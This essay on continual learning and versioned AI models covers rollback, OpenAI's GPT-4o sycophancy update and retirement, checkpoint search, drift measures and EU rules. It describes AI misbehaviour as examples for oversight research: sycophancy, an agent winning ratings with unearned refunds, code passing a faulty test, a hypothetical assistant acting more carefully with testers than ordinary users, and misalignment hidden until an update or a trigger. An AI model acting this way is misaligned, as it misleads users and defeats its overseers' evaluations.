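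The opposing view is that notes can give a model new information but not new ways of thinking. A model reading its context mostly recombines concepts it already has, whereas changing its weights could form new ones. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes today's agent memory as the fast half of a learning system that still lacks its slow half. Chan likewise calls text memory and retraining from scratch "hacks", and wants learning that builds on itself instead of starting again each time.

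Notes will probably be enough when the lesson is a fact, such as a customer's address or a change in a company's prices. They look weaker for skills that people struggle to put into words, and the experiment with Manchu and Kalamang supports this, although it used a fairly small model. But periodic retraining can also teach skills. A developer could collect its agents' best work each month and train the next version on it, and customers would get the benefit a few weeks late. Weight updates during use are necessary only where that delay would do too much harm, or where one customer's work is too unusual to be worth including in everyone's model. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* proposes a benchmark that could help show which methods are good enough, since it tests whether a system can combine new facts with old knowledge and revise outdated beliefs, whichever method it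 uses.

Retraining on agents' saved work would also make the two approaches less distinct. If the customer service agent's refund habit earned high ratings, its conversations might look like good training examples, and the next version could learn the habit in its weights. It could also learn from code that passed a faulty test. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

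## Undoing a bad change in versioned and in continually updated models

A bad habit in an AI system does less harm if people can remove it before it reaches other systems or the next model. Someone has to notice the habit, trace its cause, have a good earlier copy of the model, switch back to that copy, and repair whatever the habit has already affected. The table compares these five requirements for a model released in versions and for one whose weights keep changing during use.

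| Step | Released in versions | Continually updated |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Everyone gets the change at about the same time, so users can compare | The change may be too gradual for anyone to notice |
| Trace the cause | One release, which may combine many changes | One update among hundreds, or many small ones together |
| Have a good earlier copy | The previous version, if it was good | Many checkpoints, if the developer kept them |
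| Switch back | About a day for GPT-4o | Possibly faster, but a separate job for each customer's own copy |
| Repair what has spread | Training data, downloaded weights, customers' programs | All of these, plus every later update that built on the fault |

### Switching GPT-4o back

OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update in two stages because the quickest remedy was only partial. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery without changing the model's weights. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI says this took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The rollback began four days after OpenAI started releasing the update, so noticing the fault accounted for most of the delay.

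OpenAI withdrew the update and never published a test that isolated the cause. A developer with a saved version can undo a release it doesn't understand, which may be the greatest practical advantage of versioned training. But it needs to know the cause before it can safely reuse the rest of the update. OpenAI also admitted that its release notes said too little about what had changed, and promised to list known limitations even for small updates. That should help outsiders connect a new fault to a particular release.

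Software firms that rent OpenAI's models can also protect themselves by choosing a dated snapshot, which stays fixed. They can then test a new version before switching and return to the old one if the new one disappoints. Firms can instead choose "chat-latest", a name that OpenAI points at whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, but then they get each change when ChatGPT's users do. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models over "chat-latest" for products in regular use.

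A slower rollout can limit the damage from a bad update before anyone has to reverse it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends trying an update in the background or on a small share of real traffic, with automatic rules for accepting it or rolling it back. It also recommends keeping versions of prompts, tools and memory rules, since a change to any of these can cause a fault even if the weights stay the same.

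These measures might not have stopped the April update, which had done well in a small trial and so would have passed an automatic rule too. The survey accepts that strict checks delay useful updates, and suggests looser checks for assistants that can only read than for agents with powerful tools. A chatbot that only talks could easily be given the looser checks, even though the April update did harm through what the chatbot said.

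### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as each account received the new model. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that there was no notice period and that old GPT-4o conversations continued with GPT-5 when users opened them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit protest with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

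On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model.

The second withdrawal took much longer:

- On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.
- Business and education customers kept it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are chatbots set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.
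- The original snapshot from May 2024, which software firms could still rent, was due to end on 23 October 2026.
- The two remaining snapshots are due to end on 14 January 2027.

OpenAI announced the January 2027 date three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Versions that customers have fine-tuned are retired along with the base model. A customer can therefore lose its own working copy because of a decision it had no part in, and in most cases it can't go back.

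OpenAI (2026) said it withdrew GPT-4o in February because its use was very low and suitable replacements were available. Users had said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative ideas. OpenAI says this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which also have settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Retiring the old models let the company concentrate on the ones most people used.

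The August episode is good evidence that a developer can reverse a decision about versions within days, as long as it keeps the weights and has the computers to run them. But the older version is not always better. On OpenAI's test, the latest GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as the main GPT-5 model. Days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI still brought it back because users demanded it, and it stayed in ChatGPT for another six months.

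The protest also affected later models. OpenAI studied what people missed and built some of it into the successors, so users' reactions helped determine which traits survived. A developer can try to keep warmth without flattery, but this is still outcome-based selection, acting through a model that the company was trying to retire.

### Copies and data outside the developer's control

OpenAI could switch everyone back in a day because it decides which weights its service runs. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this power. It can release a corrected model and urge people to use it, but everyone who downloaded the faulty one can keep running it, fine-tune it and pass on the results. Fixing a fault in published weights therefore depends on thousands of people each deciding to switch, and some may prefer the faulty model.

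European law already makes some allowance for this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, including some that merely lack adequate safeguards. If users get around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, such as an open-source release. The regulation suggests further measures for providers that keep control through a website or platform, such as following up cases of misuse. That seems fair to the provider, but downloaded copies stay in use, which is a good reason to test a model much harder before publishing its weights than before offering it as a service.

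Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to make it impossible to withdraw again. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a proposal published on 7 October by a user called BlueBeba, which asks OpenAI to release the weights of retired models as an archive, without the training data, internal tools or training methods. OpenAI would no longer have to run the model, but it would also lose any way of correcting it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported just before the February withdrawal that other users were already building imitations. These are not the same model, but they can bring back the trait that people liked.

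Text a model has written can also outlast the model and carry its faults into later training, as probably happened with OpenAI's goblins. There is no evidence that the flattering answers of April 2025 entered later training, but OpenAI's account of the withdrawal doesn't mention removing those answers or users' ratings of them.

The faulty version in that case was in use for only about three and a half days. If a developer trained its next model on ten weeks of feedback, only about 5 per cent of that feedback would come from the faulty version, assuming steady use. The developer can easily remove it if every record is labelled with the model that produced it. Screenshots and copied answers on public websites have no such label, and a later pretraining run may include them.

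A developer that can't return to a copy of the model from before a fault may try to train the fault away instead. *Conditional misalignment*, a post on LessWrong, shows why this is risky. It describes models that were first fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on quite different subjects, and then trained on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests for misbehaviour and still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of code. Returning to a copy from before the fault avoids the risk that the fault is merely hidden.

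### What a rollback discards

Restoring an old checkpoint of a continually learning model also erases anything useful it has learned since, which might include a new programming library, a company's house style or the correction of an earlier fault. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it kept its March update to preserve other gains.

Frequent checkpoints make the learning lost in a rollback very small if someone notices the fault quickly. Suppose one developer saves a checkpoint every five hours, as often as Cursor releases them, and another releases a version every ten weeks. If both notice a fault after three days, the first loses a little over three days of learning, while the second loses ten weeks of improvements. If both notice only after six months, the first loses about six months of learning, and the second loses three releases, or about seven months of work. Frequent checkpoints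 are therefore almost no help with faults that take months to notice, which are the kind the gradual failure stories describe.

Saved checkpoints can also help trace the cause. Six months of five-hour updates produce about 860 checkpoints. A developer can test the middle one to see whether the fault began before or after it, then repeat the test on the half where the fault began. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough to find the first faulty checkpoint. Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a program.

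The method fails if there is no single faulty update. When flattery rises slightly every five hours, the checkpoint the search picks depends on how much flattery the developer decided to count as too much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that harm from a learning model could come from its original training, what it learned in use, or both, and suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learned after release.

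With such logs, a developer could return to a good checkpoint and repeat the later training without the suspect data. This would keep some of the useful learning, but the logged conversations came from a model that already had the fault. If the model had flattered users for months, they might have come to expect flattery and rated honest answers badly, so deleting the worst answers might not be enough.

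Separate copies for each customer multiply this work. In Chan's scenario, every Fortune 500 company runs its own constantly changing model. If all 500 models developed the same fault at different times, ten tests for each would mean 5,000 tests, and then 500 decisions about how much learning to give up. Some firms would probably refuse to give any up, especially if their copy had become good at work that no other copy could do. However, separate copies contain some faults better, since a bad lesson from one firm's data needn't reach the others.

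Storage is a smaller obstacle. At about a terabyte each, 860 checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would take up about 860 terabytes. The developer could reduce this by keeping every checkpoint from the past week and only one from each earlier week. After six months, about 60 checkpoints would remain, and a rollback would discard at most one extra week of training.

Switching back may disturb other systems that have adapted to the change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery. A second uses that estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to warn nurses about a patient. The maker of the first system improves its estimates for elderly patients. The other two now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them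 on, so their warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed either system. The paper does not discuss rollback, but if the hospital adjusted the other two systems to the new scores and the maker then withdrew its update, the hospital would have to adjust them again.

Text memory avoids much of this trouble because people can delete a bad note. The hospital's problem can still arise, since the agent may already have written other notes or taken actions based on the bad one.

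### Why a test of one checkpoint expires

When a government institute tests a frozen model, it tests the same weights that people will use, so the results stay valid until the next version. The Oxford post describes a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then keeps learning while in use. When it refuses requests, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less, and the report on its refusals is no longer accurate even though nobody has attacked the model.

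CodeBot could also become better at exploiting security flaws by working with people who study them for good reasons. Or it could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and be more careful with testers than with ordinary users. These are thought experiments, and according to the post, continual learning in the most advanced models is probably some way off. But refusals could plausibly weaken through use, since Zhao and colleagues and Shao and colleagues found this in agents that only stored text.

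Passing a test before an update also can't guarantee good behaviour after it. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this mathematically for tests that look only at a model's answers, and demonstrate it with language models they deliberately trained to behave well until an update. Their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. The developer of a versioned model can test again after training and before release, which is simple but expensive. A developer that updates every few hours has to fit the tests into those hours or release models it has only partly tested.

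One cheap test is to ask each new version the same questions and count how often it acts differently. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, defines the drift between two consecutive versions as

D(t, t+1) = P[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)],

where x is a request and g_t(x) is the kind of action version t takes, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising a payment. If 12 of 1,000 test requests get a different kind of action, drift is 1.2 per cent. Some of the changes may be improvements, so the figure only identifies which requests people should inspect.

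Small drifts can add up. The drift between the first version and version n can be as large as all the drifts in between combined:

D(0, n) ≤ D(0, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(n−1, n).

If each of 100 updates changes how the model acts on 0.1 per cent of requests, the last model may act differently from the first on up to 10 per cent of them, or almost identically if later updates reverse earlier ones. Only a direct comparison of the two models can show which has happened.

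This measure would probably have missed the flattery of April 2025, because the model still answered, but with more praise. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content of answers as well. Content scores can also miss differences. *DoppelVet* (2026) studies agents that save lessons and workflows from experience, and notes that the program checking two updates can rate them equally successful even though one is less safe. For example, two saved notes might both raise a customer service agent's ratings, one by explaining how to solve problems and the other by recommending refunds that customers aren't owed.

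*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends that developers test the whole system before deployment, including its stored memories and tools, and that they use different scores from the ones that selected the update. Both steps would help here. In April 2025, OpenAI instead used thumbs ratings both to select an update and to test it.

Testing can also be built into training. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) proposes running small tests each time training changes the model, to detect sudden changes in ability. Tests this small are practical to run every few hours, but they will cover only a few of the ways a model can go wrong. It would probably be sensible to combine them with a full evaluation whenever the model has changed enough since the last one.

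The Oxford post expresses hope that researchers will eventually look inside the model instead. If they knew which internal features make it refuse dangerous requests, they could check after every update whether those features were still there. This might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. It would go beyond the tests that Bakman and colleagues criticise, but the existing methods describe a fixed model, and tracking features through millions of updates is still an unsolved problem.

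### Rules on learning after release

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses learning after release, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, if such a system keeps learning once it is on the market, its developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain.

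A high-risk system also has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must pass again after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Digital Omnibus has amended Article 43, and the Commission's page does not yet show the new text, so the details may have changed.

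These rules are not yet in force. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, finds the boundary between a routine update and a substantial one unclear. In one of its examples, a company retrains a hiring system on the past year's applications, which slightly changes how accurately the system judges different groups. In another, a supplier replaces the language model underneath such a system with a newer one. In both cases, whether the change counts as substantial depends largely on what the provider foresaw in the first assessment. Providers can therefore avoid later assessments by describing future changes broadly in the first one. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this.

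The exception suits a system that learns within narrow limits, such as one that adjusts a risk score to new patients. It is a poor fit for an open-ended agent, because the provider can't describe in advance what the agent will learn from thousands of different jobs. A precise description would soon be out of date, so an honest one would have to be too vague to assess.

There are two larger gaps. First, the rule on feedback loops covers systems that keep learning after release, but it is doubtful whether the rule also covers the loop created when a developer freezes each version and trains the next on users' ratings, though a new version may need its own assessment. Second, a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so, as CERRE notes, it has no initial assessment to compare an update with. These provisions would therefore probably not have applied to the GPT-4o update even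 if they had been in force.

CERRE also finds the law unclear on A/B tests, which are one of the main ways users' reactions affect which model is chosen. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing "in real-world conditions". It provides a regulated way to run such tests on high-risk systems, but apparently not on general-purpose models. Developers would face heavy costs if every A/B test counted as a release, but if none did, they could try many versions on the public before any release duties applied.

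The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make to a device's software and how it will test them, so the FDA can judge the plan instead of each update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites guiding principles for these plans that the FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2023. The approach works best where a device has one narrow purpose and doctors eventually learn whether it was right. Its main weakness is that an update covered by the plan can still disrupt systems that rely on the device, as in CERRE's hospital example.

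AI companies also set their own rules on when to repeat a safety test. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it checked models that might be at the frontier of capability for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Outside and internal teams also attacked frontier models and risky new products to test them. An update to an existing chatbot's personality would not necessarily have triggered either kind of test, which is partly why OpenAI later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

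A trigger based on large releases would work even less well for a model that never has one. The Oxford post proposes drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once a model had moved a certain distance from the one that evaluators tested. How often this happens depends on which model the developer measures from. Suppose the limit is a change in 2 per cent of the model's actions, and each five-hour update changes 0.1 per cent. A developer that compares each update only with the one before will never have to test again, while one that compares each update with the last fully evaluated model could reach the limit after 20 updates, or about four days.
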